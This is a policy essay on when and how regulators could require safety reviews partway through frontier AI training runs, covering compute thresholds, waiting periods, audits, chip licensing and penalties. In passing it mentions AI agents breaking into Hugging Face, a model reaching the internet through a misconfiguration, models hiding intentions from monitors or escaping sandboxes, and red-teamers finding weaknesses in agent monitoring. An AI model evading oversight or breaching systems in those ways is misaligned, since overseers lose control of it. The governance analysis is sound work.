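A developer could also avoid a loss limit by delaying the learning rate decay. If the limit is 0.80, it could hold the learning rate high and keep training at a measured loss of 0.81, even if a decay would lower the loss by 2%, to 0.794. To prevent this, the rule should apply to the loss of a copy of the model trained with a decaying learning rate. Daily copies would be unnecessary, because the developer could make the first when the undecayed loss came within, say, 3% of the limit, and use it to estimate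 how much the next decay would lower the loss.

### From the quarter mark to the finished model

Even a fair test of the half-trained model leaves open what the finished model will do. Loss is fairly predictable over this distance. The two curves above, with floors of 0.3 and 0.6, gave almost the same loss at four times the compute. Predicting abilities from loss is harder. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains an attempt based on how long a model's text could pass for a person's before a judge noticed. Assuming that loss keeps following its scaling law, Liu estimated that a scaled-up GPT able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. Less than three years later, OpenAI reported groundbreaking mathematics from a model with a loss of about 0.76. By then, OpenAI's models had gained reasoning methods that a forecast from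 pretraining alone leaves out.

Khatri and colleagues' forecasts of reinforcement-learning results are more encouraging, but they used a third to half of the stage's compute. They also tracked only one kind of task, which the model practised throughout. They are therefore weak evidence about whether a test in the middle of pretraining can predict abilities after reinforcement learning, such as hacking.

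Scores on long tasks are especially likely to mislead reviewers. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed. If a model at the quarter mark gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes the whole task less than once in 1,000 attempts, and testers who try it 100 times will very likely see only failures. If the finished model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task in about 12% of attempts. Reviewers who score the steps separately would see the 70% at the quarter mark and could work out how often a model at 90% would complete the task before deciding whether training should continue.

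## Reviews at stages, dates and waiting periods

A rule can also set a review without measuring anything about the run. The review falls due when a new stage of training begins, when a date arrives, or when a particular event happens, such as the first time staff use the model for their own work. With a stage review, the model clause might read:

*A developer shall not begin reinforcement learning before the model passes a safety review.*

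For the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model, this review comes when pretraining ends. That is 83% of the way through the run in the earlier example, but 50% if reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining. The developer doesn't need to know the percentage in advance, because either way the review comes just before the model starts practising tasks with tools. The drawback is that nobody has to examine the model during pretraining, when a thief could already steal partly trained weights.

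### OpenAI's reviews around reinforcement learning

OpenAI came close to endorsing such a rule on 28 September 2026, when it called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It describes turning this documentation into safety cases as an aspiration. AI models show new and complex behaviour at each level of capability, which makes it hard to assess them as rigorously as engineers assess aircraft or nuclear power plants.

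Safety cases usually support a decision about whether to use a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for continuing to train is harder to make because the model it covers does not exist yet. Reviewers have a checkpoint from the start of the stage, but the argument has to hold for any model that training produces from it before the next review.

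The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the September guidelines under alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, developers should clean their training data and avoid rewarding a model for cheating at its tasks. They should also track whether the model recognises tests, and set thresholds for blocking. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide its intentions from monitors. For containment, staff should use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which the model works. Monitoring should include an alert system that can reach someone on call and pause a run automatically.

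A reviewer could check most of these precautions without knowing how long the run will last. But a sandbox that contained a checkpoint from early in the stage may not contain the finished model, so a long stage needs more than one review. OpenAI's wording allows repeated reviews because it covers continuing a run as well as starting one. A regulator that adopted this wording would have to add the interval between reviews.

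OpenAI had already held back a stage in practice. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Preliminary evidence then suggested that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer. Meanwhile, staff used smaller runs and evaluations to study how the models behaved, check the safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. OpenAI later reported that the hold had ended on 28 August.

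How much a smaller run reveals depends on how much smaller it is. On the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted, with B = 2, a stage that uses 3 × M of compute achieves 90% of the possible gain, while a trial on the same model with a tenth of that compute achieves about 8%. If a dangerous ability appears only in the upper half of the curve, the trial will miss it. When OpenAI announced the hold, it did not say what results would end it or who would judge them.

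The scheme that OpenAI published on 18 November divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, the company trains, tests and uses the model inside sandboxes. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment it becomes available to other people and organisations. Before each advance, safety reviewers judge whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. During research, OpenAI is less certain of the model's alignment, so it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. It also trains frontier models without live internet access. As access widens, alignment and controls on the surrounding system matter more.

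Pretraining and reinforcement learning both appear to belong to the research stage. The first review this scheme requires between stages therefore comes when the model is ready for staff to use, late in the run or after it. The September guidelines are closer to a mid-run review, although OpenAI says it now also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

OpenAI makes these decisions itself, and no outside body appears to have a vote. Its Safety Advisory Group may review them, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the company's 2025 rules, under which the advisory group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

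First internal use can also trigger a review, but an episode from July suggests that one review beforehand is not enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. The model would probably have passed a review before first use, because that review would have relied on the old tests. A better rule would require one review before a small group gets access and another after the group has used the model for a few weeks, before everyone else gets access.

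### How much the EU's Code leaves to the developer

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which covers models with systemic risk, distinguishes two levels of assessment. Companies that sign the Code carry out "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose. They can define these points by time, training compute, development stage, user access, the amount of computation the model uses to answer, or its "affordances", meaning the tools and permissions it has. Automated tests are enough for these evaluations, which need not meet the chapter's standards for full ones.

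The full process has four steps. The company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. It must complete this process before it puts the model on the market, and repeat it if it has good reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Worrying results from a lighter evaluation can lead to a full assessment earlier, but the chapter does not require one at any particular point in training.

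A developer has to describe and justify its trigger points in a safety framework, which the AI Office can see. That still leaves a wide choice. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model takes 100 days to pretrain, and reinforcement learning at the same speed takes another 21. Three developers could test it at very different times:

| Trigger the developer chooses | When the lighter evaluations take place |
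|---|---|
| Every 91 days | 75% of the run |
| The end of each stage | 83% and 100% |
| 10^25 FLOP and each fourfold increase | 9% and 34% |

All three could call their trigger points appropriate, but only the third would test the model in the first half of the run.

The Code's third draft, from March 2025, was more specific and would have required developers to define milestones before training started, at points where the risk could increase materially. Its examples included every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute, phases of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and set levels of training loss or test performance. The draft also asked for procedures to recognise changes serious enough to justify a pause in development. The final text of July 2025 kept the trigger points but dropped the compute multiples. The multiples were only examples and never binding, but without them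 an official who thinks a developer's tests are too far apart has no figure in the text to cite.

Internal use gets less attention than release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company applies European and Californian rules, covers models deployed externally, but covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets round human oversight. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and will revise a report if later training changes what the model can do.

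### Reviews by the calendar

Proposals often use calendar intervals, partly because anyone can check whether a date has arrived without access to the developer's systems. According to The Decoder, the legislation Anthropic proposed in June would require a risk report at least every six months.

Many training runs are shorter than six months. If reports are due every 182 days and a 100-day run starts at a random moment, the chance that a due date falls during the run is 100/182, or 55%. For a six-week reinforcement-learning stage, the chance is 23%. An interval of 91 days would guarantee at least one due date during a 100-day run, but the first could fall anywhere in the run's first 91 days.

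Starting the clock with the run makes the timing more regular. Suppose a review is due every 30 days. The cluster used in an earlier example, with 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation, performs about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. The table compares a 90-day run on this cluster with one in which the developer doubles the number of chips on day 45:

| Day of review | Compute with steady hardware | Share of the run | Compute with doubled hardware | Share of the run |
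|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 33% | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 22% |
| 60 | 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 67% | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 56% |
| 90 | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 100% | 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 100% |

Doubling the hardware makes the first two reviews come earlier as a share of the run and doubles the compute between the last two. This is tolerable because no more than 44% of the run passes between reviews. A tenfold increase on day 45 would do more harm, because the first review would come at 6% of the run and the second at 39%, after 6.5 times as much compute as the first.

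A regulator could shorten the interval between reviews in proportion to the number of chips. If the hardware doubled on day 45, the second review would fall halfway through day 53 instead of on day 60, and later reviews would follow every 15 days. But the rule would then depend on a rough count of compute as well as a date.

The first interval is the weakest part of a calendar rule. By day 30, even the run with steady hardware has used ten times the EU compute threshold without a review. A regulator could require a review before the run starts, or cap the compute the developer may use before the first review.

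### Anthropic's waiting period and delayed run

A waiting period begins when training ends, and the developer may not use the model for a particular purpose until the period is over. Anthropic adopted one in November to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

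Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says that Anthropic's wait does not apply to safety work. Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified agency could extend the legally required wait. He compares the wait to a reactor's control rod because it gives people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one, and keeps that loop from accelerating out of control.

If every generation of models needs help from the finished generation before it, a wait of w days allows at most 365/w generations a year, even if the rest of the work takes no time. The limit is 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days and four with 90.

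The wait makes less difference when a company finishes models less often. Suppose it finishes a new frontier model every 120 days. With a 14-day wait, it can use each model to help develop the next one for 106 of those days. A 60-day wait leaves 60 days and a 90-day wait leaves 30, and the company can keep using older models throughout.

The wait comes too late to change the training run that has just finished. Unlike a hold point, it does not require the model to pass anything. Unless an agency extends it, the wait ends on schedule even if testers have found a problem or have not finished looking. Fourteen days is enough for the two weeks of tests assumed in earlier examples. The 90 days at the top of Amodei's range is close to the three months that ONR typically advises nuclear operators to allow for a permission.

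Amodei wants risk assessments before training and before internal deployment, but these would not guarantee a review during the run. Under his second principle, as summarised in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), government agencies or organisations they license would also test models, and the government could block internal training if the risk was unacceptable.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and has used the time to improve its safeguards. Amodei says the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by then, and he denies that any safety or security incident prompted the delay. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than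 100 others will follow. Amodei says the delay also helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but it supports Shevlane and colleagues' view that a developer can do useful work during a pause.

### Objections to Amodei's plan

Some critics think the waits are too short. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI as saying that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The arithmetic supports Yoon on the 14-day wait. A limit of four to six generations a year would also do little until AI had sped development up well beyond one generation every 120 days, though that is presumably the situation Amodei fears.

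Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to approving models case by case. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so companies could continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". The same objection applies to a review at a quarter of the run or at a loss of 0.80, and a longer waiting period would not resolve it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further, with a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

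Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI agrees with much of the essay but, citing Anthropic's lobbying, doubts that the company will support laws that match it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft from October that would let the government block a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A model halfway through training would rarely meet that standard. Bullock had called the draft "pretty reasonable" that month, though weaker than a competing bill.

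thezvi supports independent audits for risk assessments but asks who would do them. He does not know how to write a requirement that a determined company could not game. He says Anthropic has already written one framework for California's law and uses a separate policy for itself.

Others think the plan gives regulators too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei gives no thought to controlling the officials who could shut AI down, and that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules. Hot Air suspects that the outside auditors would come from organisations with ties to Anthropic. These worries are reasonable when a review depends on an official's judgement. They apply less to a fixed wait, where an official only has to count the days, but more to an agency's power to extend it.

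Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, which an OpenAI employee wrote in a personal capacity shortly before Amodei's essay, warns against policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a disease, but the writer supports laws to keep people in control of AI development. A waiting period bars a new model from both routine programming on its successors and directing that work. The burden is limited because the wait lasts for weeks and older models can do the programming, but it is greater for a company that waits alone. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was delaying its next run.

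### When a stage begins and when a model is finished

The developer usually decides when a stage has begun or a model is finished. The start of reinforcement learning is obvious if staff stop one training program and start another. But a developer could mix a few practice tasks into pretraining from the first day and gradually increase their share, so that no new stage began on a particular day.

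The end of training can be just as unclear. OpenAI noted in 2025 that it could improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". If a developer never stopped training and gave its researchers updated weights every morning, a 14-day wait that starts when training ends would never begin. Depending on how the rule was worded, researchers might never be allowed to use the model, or might be allowed to use it immediately.

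One option is to require a review before anyone first uses the weights for anything except tests, regardless of how far training has progressed. Access logs can show when such use began, and the rule works even if the developer mixes its training stages. However, staff could describe ordinary work as testing, and a model that escapes during training may do harm before its first use. If the developer updates the model daily, the rule would cover only the first version unless every new version counted separately.

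A definition based on a frozen copy can cover later versions. The developer saves a copy of the weights that nobody may alter and records its digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if any weight changes. A waiting-period rule could then bar each copy from helping with research on future models until it is 14 days old. Researchers at the company with daily updates would always use the weights from two weeks earlier, and nobody would have to decide whether training had ended. The rule would also cover checkpoints from an unfinished run. But a small repair to the model creates a new copy and restarts the 14-day wait, so the developer might put off fixing a minor safety fault.

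Frozen copies work less well for reviews, because testers cannot spend two weeks on a new copy every day. The regulator could let each passed review cover later copies from the same run until compute had grown by 10%. That would be a fixed-multiple schedule with r = 1.1, and it would still require eight reviews as a run went from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, counting the one at the start.

A change in the training objective, meaning what the training program rewards, is easier to find in the developer's code. Instella-MoE was trained in six stages, but the first four, from pretraining to fine-tuning on example answers, all trained the model to predict the next token. If a new stage begins only when the objective changes, those four count as one, and reviews would be due before each of the last two, preference training and reinforcement learning. This schedule would miss a model that learned to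 operate a computer from written examples during fine-tuning.

These definitions give different results for different kinds of run:

| Definition | Separate stages | Practice tasks mixed in from the first day | Training that never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | before staff start work with the model | the same | once, unless each version counts |
| Frozen copy | for each copy the developer wants to use | the same | for every update |
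| Change in objective | before preference training and again before reinforcement learning | on the first day, when the output is noise | only if the objective changes |

A regulator could instead define a stage by the model's permissions, which the Code of Practice already allows as a trigger. The review would be due before the developer first let the model run code, open a browser or connect to a network during training. Staff have to configure such access, which leaves a record of when it began. But the record shows only the access they meant to give. In September, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet through a misconfiguration. The developer with mixed stages might also let its model run code from the first day, long before the model was able to make use of that access. Permissions would then not mark a useful later time for a review, and the regulator would have to return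 to fixed amounts of compute.

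## Checking how far a run has gone and enforcing the review

The developer knows best when a review is due, and it also gains the most from delaying it. A regulator that doesn't want to rely on the developer's word has to establish how much compute the developer has used, for which run, and whether the review happened before training passed the review point.

### Logs, bills, power and people

On a large cluster, a scheduling program assigns chips to each job and records the job's name, the number of chips, and the start and end times. An auditor can multiply chips by hours and convert the result into FLOP. But the developer names the jobs and keeps the logs, so the auditor also needs a record that somebody else keeps, such as a cloud provider's bill.

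Suppose a run on the earlier cluster of 100,000 chips has an estimated total of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP and a review due at 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Halfway through day 23, the provider has billed the developer for 54 million chip-hours. The developer's logs assign 48 million of these to the run, or 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the other 6 million to "infrastructure tests". If the logs are accurate, the review is due after another two and a half days of training, but if the tests were really training, it is due now.

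Electricity records, which the utility company keeps, offer a similar check. They show how much power a site uses, but not what the computation is for. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that an outside observer cannot distinguish a data centre training a new model from one serving customers. This is probably too strong for pretraining, which keeps a whole cluster at a steady load for weeks, whereas customer demand varies with the time of day. The claim is more accurate for reinforcement learning, where chips can spend much of their time generating text, as they do when serving customers.

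The developer can prove which model the reviewers tested by sending the regulator a digital fingerprint of a saved checkpoint on the day it is saved. Nobody can calculate the fingerprint before the weights exist, so the weights must have existed by that day. When reviewers later receive the file, they calculate its fingerprint and compare it with the one the developer sent.

A matching fingerprint does not show that training stopped at that checkpoint. The auditor also needs job logs to confirm that no job loaded those weights, or later ones, during the hold, except for tests. Power records cannot confirm this, because a sensible developer gives the chips other work while it waits.

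Staff can explain what the records leave out, for example that the infrastructure tests were actually training. Kodama and Chen describe the legal protection for staff who report problems. California forbids retaliation against employees based in the state who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of SB 53, including a breach of the company's own published safety policy. Since August 2026, workers with contracts under EU law have had enforceable protection too, and the AI Office runs an online tool for reports. This evidence depends on staff coming forward, so auditors should also have the right to interview them.

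### Re-running parts of the training

Logs and bills count chip-hours but don't prove that a given set of weights came out of them. Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a way to prove this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model from DeepMind. His scheme works as follows:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
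2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, with the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints.
3. Inspectors read the records from a random sample of chips, and the developer has to show which run produced each fingerprint.
4. The inspectors re-run randomly chosen stretches of the transcript and check that each one ends at the weights the developer reported.
5. Governments track sales of chips, so that nobody can train on a large hidden stock.

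The sample can be small. If a secret run uses 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 1,000.

For a progress rule, the fourth step matters most. A developer that wants a late review has to make the run look shorter than it was by leaving steps out of the transcript. The remaining steps then don't lead from one checkpoint to the next. If the developer divides the run into 10,000 stretches and a tenth are false, inspectors who re-run 30 have a 96% chance of finding a false one, using only 0.3% of the run's compute. The drawback is that storing 10,000 checkpoints of the 400-billion-parameter model would take at least 8 million gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter.

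Researchers have demonstrated parts of this on small models. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) had the developer commit in advance to the random numbers a run would use. They also relied on a model being temporarily better than usual at predicting text it has just seen, which lets an inspector check whether the developer used a given text at the point in the run that it claims. Their tests caught all the attacks known from earlier research on the problem.

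A re-run often fails to match the original exactly, even when the developer is honest. Different chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and the small differences grow as training continues. Inspectors therefore have to accept approximate matches, which gives a dishonest developer some room to cheat. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, got exact matches across three types of Nvidia chip by controlling the rounding. Their largest model had 117 million parameters, about 3,400 times fewer than the invented model. Nobody appears to have shown the complete scheme working on a frontier run, and the on-chip record is still a design.

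Research on treaties has since combined such checks with others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each layer missed a violation half the time, and the misses were independent, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI this way, but that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

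The New Indian Express uses the history of arms control to cast doubt on verification. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Satellites could count the missiles covered by later agreements, but nothing outside a data centre can measure how fast an AI system is improving itself. This is a serious difficulty between rival states, but a national regulator has an easier task because it can enter the building, demand the logs and question the staff.

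### Chips that stop when their licence runs out

Another approach would make the hardware enforce the hold. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a valid licence from a regulator. If the licence covers a set amount of computation, the chip counts its operations and stops when it reaches that amount. The regulator then issues a new licence, signed with a code that the chip can check without an internet connection.

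Suppose a review is due at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The regulator licenses each of the cluster's 100,000 chips for 2.5 × 10^20 operations. At 40% utilisation, the licences run out after just over seven days, and training cannot continue until the model passes the review and the regulator signs new ones.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a manufacturer could deliver as a software update. Public documentation suggests that Nvidia's H100 already has the security features this version needs. Someone with physical access and expensive equipment might defeat it, though doing so reliably on thousands of chips would be hard. This too is a design, and no large AI cluster appears to use such licences.

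All operations also count against a licence, whatever their purpose. Serving customers would use up the allowance as fast as training, and a developer could move its run to chips with allowance left. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 17 such clusters at the end of 2025. To limit a single run, the regulator would have to license every chip the company can use, or the chips would have to detect when they are being used for training. Licensing is therefore better suited to capping a company's total computing than to timing a review.

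### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside the company can do without most of these measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. He cites banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access.

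Anthropic's arrangement began in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio and Faculty, Accenture's AI business, have more limited access and publication rights.

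OpenAI had not presented its own plan by 19 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Its November agreements with four outside organisations are a partial step towards one. An employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had already spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents. They found several new weaknesses, according to METR.

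It is only partly clear how much of a run in progress an embedded evaluator could see. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak to employees, but that no standards yet exist for what information they should have. An evaluator with the same access as a risk team could probably see when a run started, which checkpoints exist and when staff plan the next stage.

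The main gap is model architecture, which Anthropic keeps off limits. But it generally tries to share it after internal approval when the matter justifies it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. If the restriction covers the number of parameters used per token, an evaluator can't calculate compute from the model and the data and has to count chip-hours instead.

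Secrecy is less of an obstacle to publishing the result. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company cannot share publicly. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was separate from the embedded team's work, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. A progress rule only requires publishing whether the review took place in time, and a competitor would learn almost nothing from that.

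In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He says they will spend most of their capacity keeping up with documents, whereas large banks have teams of resident examiners. He is probably right about a full risk assessment, but comparing the job logs with the cloud bill once a week is much less work. None of the announced arrangements appears to let an evaluator stop a run, so somebody else has to act on what the evaluators find.

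### Adding split runs together

A developer can also keep accurate records but avoid review by dividing the training so that no part reaches a review point. Suppose the first review is due at 10^25 FLOP. One company trains a model for 9 × 10^24 FLOP and passes the weights to a subsidiary, which trains it for another 9 × 10^24. If all training of the same weights counts as one run, whichever company does it, the total is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the review is overdue.

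Cases where the models have separate weights are more difficult. A developer could have ten teams each train a specialist model to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, on subjects such as biology or program code. It could then sell the models as a single system that sends each question to the right specialist. Training the whole system would take 9 × 10^25 FLOP, although no single model in it would need a review.

A rule could add together runs that one developer or several companies under common control intend to combine in one system. Intention is harder to prove than shared weights, but budgets, design documents and staff can provide evidence. The definition has to stay narrow, because a company could describe everything it trains as serving one purpose. American banking law addresses a similar way of avoiding a threshold. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and add up what one person pays in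 on the same day. Splitting payments to avoid a report is itself an offence.

When records are missing, the regulator should presume that the compute went towards the run. In the example of the 54 million chip-hours, it could count the 6 million under "infrastructure tests" unless the developer shows what they produced. It could also assume a high utilisation, say 50%, at which they would amount to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Otherwise, a developer would do better by losing its records than by keeping them. Honest developers lose logs too, so the rule should ignore small gaps and accept other proof, such as the results of the tests.

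### Who may order a pause

The European Union has the strongest powers now in force, but they are better suited to models on the market than to models in training. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information and conduct evaluations. Article 93 lets it ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce these measures with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

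The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pretraining run, and developers that have not signed the Code of Practice can expect more requests for access throughout it. An official could therefore ask about a run in progress. A request to reduce a systemic risk might include a pause, but the Act does not expressly give the Commission the power to stop training.

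California's SB 53 applies to developers once they have begun training a large enough model. It requires no mid-run review, but it makes a large developer's published safety framework binding. If a developer promised in its framework to hold a review 25% of the way through a run and then skipped it, the state could seek up to $1 million per violation. The Decoder groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as transparency measures that Anthropic supported. A transparency law can expose a missed review, but a regulator would need separate authority to stop the run.

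One of two federal proposals that go further is the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by thezvi, says it combines strong rule-making powers with an emergency shutdown authority. An agency with broad rule-making powers could perhaps require a mid-run review even if Congress had not written one into the law.

Bullock considers Anthropic's draft bill weaker in both respects, but it does seem to cover a model in training. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, reads it as letting the federal government restrict a model's development as well as its deployment and internal use. To do so, the agency must show that a catastrophe is imminent and that no alternative would prevent it, and the court must weigh the harm to the developer. Calvin also thinks the draft would stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that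 suspend a model's development, and argues that it could leave the public with less protection than existing law.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied in a post that thezvi reproduces. The Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, and would support the request with an independent evaluator's assessment. Cimino agrees that the bar for using this power must not be so high that nobody ever uses it, and says Anthropic will revise the language on state law.

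None of these texts allows a run to be stopped just because a review was missed. Proof that training has passed 25% without a review would not meet the test in Anthropic's draft, because it would not show that a disaster is imminent. A law based on the model clause could avoid arguments over whether disaster is imminent by letting an official halt a run based on its compute count and the lack of a passed review.

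Enforcement also needs to be fast, because training continues while a court decides. Cimino compares the proposed power to emergency action on workplace safety. In those cases, as thezvi points out, a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the company. The same procedure would work for training runs.

Governments and courts are already testing how far older laws reach. thezvi's *AI #173* reports that in June the White House used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline. This stopped deployment but not training. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist. If they succeed, the court will have restricted models still in development without any statute on AI training.

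### Penalties that cost more than the hold

A developer that cared only about money would skip a review whenever the likely penalty was smaller than the cost of stopping. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the range that Denain and Wu use, the cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3.6 to $7.2 million a day, so a 14-day hold with idle chips costs $50 to $101 million. California's maximum fine for one violation equals the cost of three to seven hours of that hold.

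If the developer thinks it has an even chance of escaping detection, the penalty has to be twice the gain. That means at least $100 to $200 million for the idle chips alone, and a delayed release can cost far more. If a hypothetical new model would add $20 billion a year in revenue, a two-week delay would cost the developer about $770 million, so the penalty would have to exceed $1.5 billion. For a hypothetical company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum fine of 3% would be about that much, but the Commission would have to impose the maximum.

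An alternative is to take away what the developer gained. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models built on data they had obtained improperly, as in its 2021 settlement with the photo-app company Everalbum. A regulator could similarly order a developer to delete all weights trained past the review point and return to the checkpoint from 25%. On the 90-day run, the loss would grow with the overrun:

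| Progress when the regulator finds out | Training lost | Cost of repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.5 days | $16 to $32 million |
| 60% | 31.5 days | $113 to $227 million |
| 100% | 67.5 days | $243 to $486 million |

To order a developer to delete a model, the regulator would not need to know the company's revenue or guess what a delay is worth. Deletion works less well once the developer has used the model to generate training data for another one, so the order would have to cover that data and any weights trained on it.

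### The pressure to pass

The same costs put pressure on reviewers to finish quickly. The Code of Practice recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. A mid-run hold of that length would leave chips idle for four weeks and cost this developer $101 to $202 million, so each day the reviewers saved would save it millions.

Developers currently choose their reviewers and sometimes pay them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. METR takes no money from AI companies. Bullock criticises Anthropic's draft bill for not requiring auditors to have a government licence. Without that requirement, he expects auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Cimino says Anthropic is still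 considering how to prevent such "evaluator shopping".

A regulator could reduce the pressure by assigning the reviewers itself and paying them from a levy on all large developers. It could also fix a minimum length for the hold, so that nobody gains from a hurried pass. The developer would still lose more from a failed review than from a successful one, and honest reviewers can disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If crossing it had triggered a hold, someone would have had to decide between the two readings while the chips stood idle. The rule should name that person in advance, and the person should not work for the developer.

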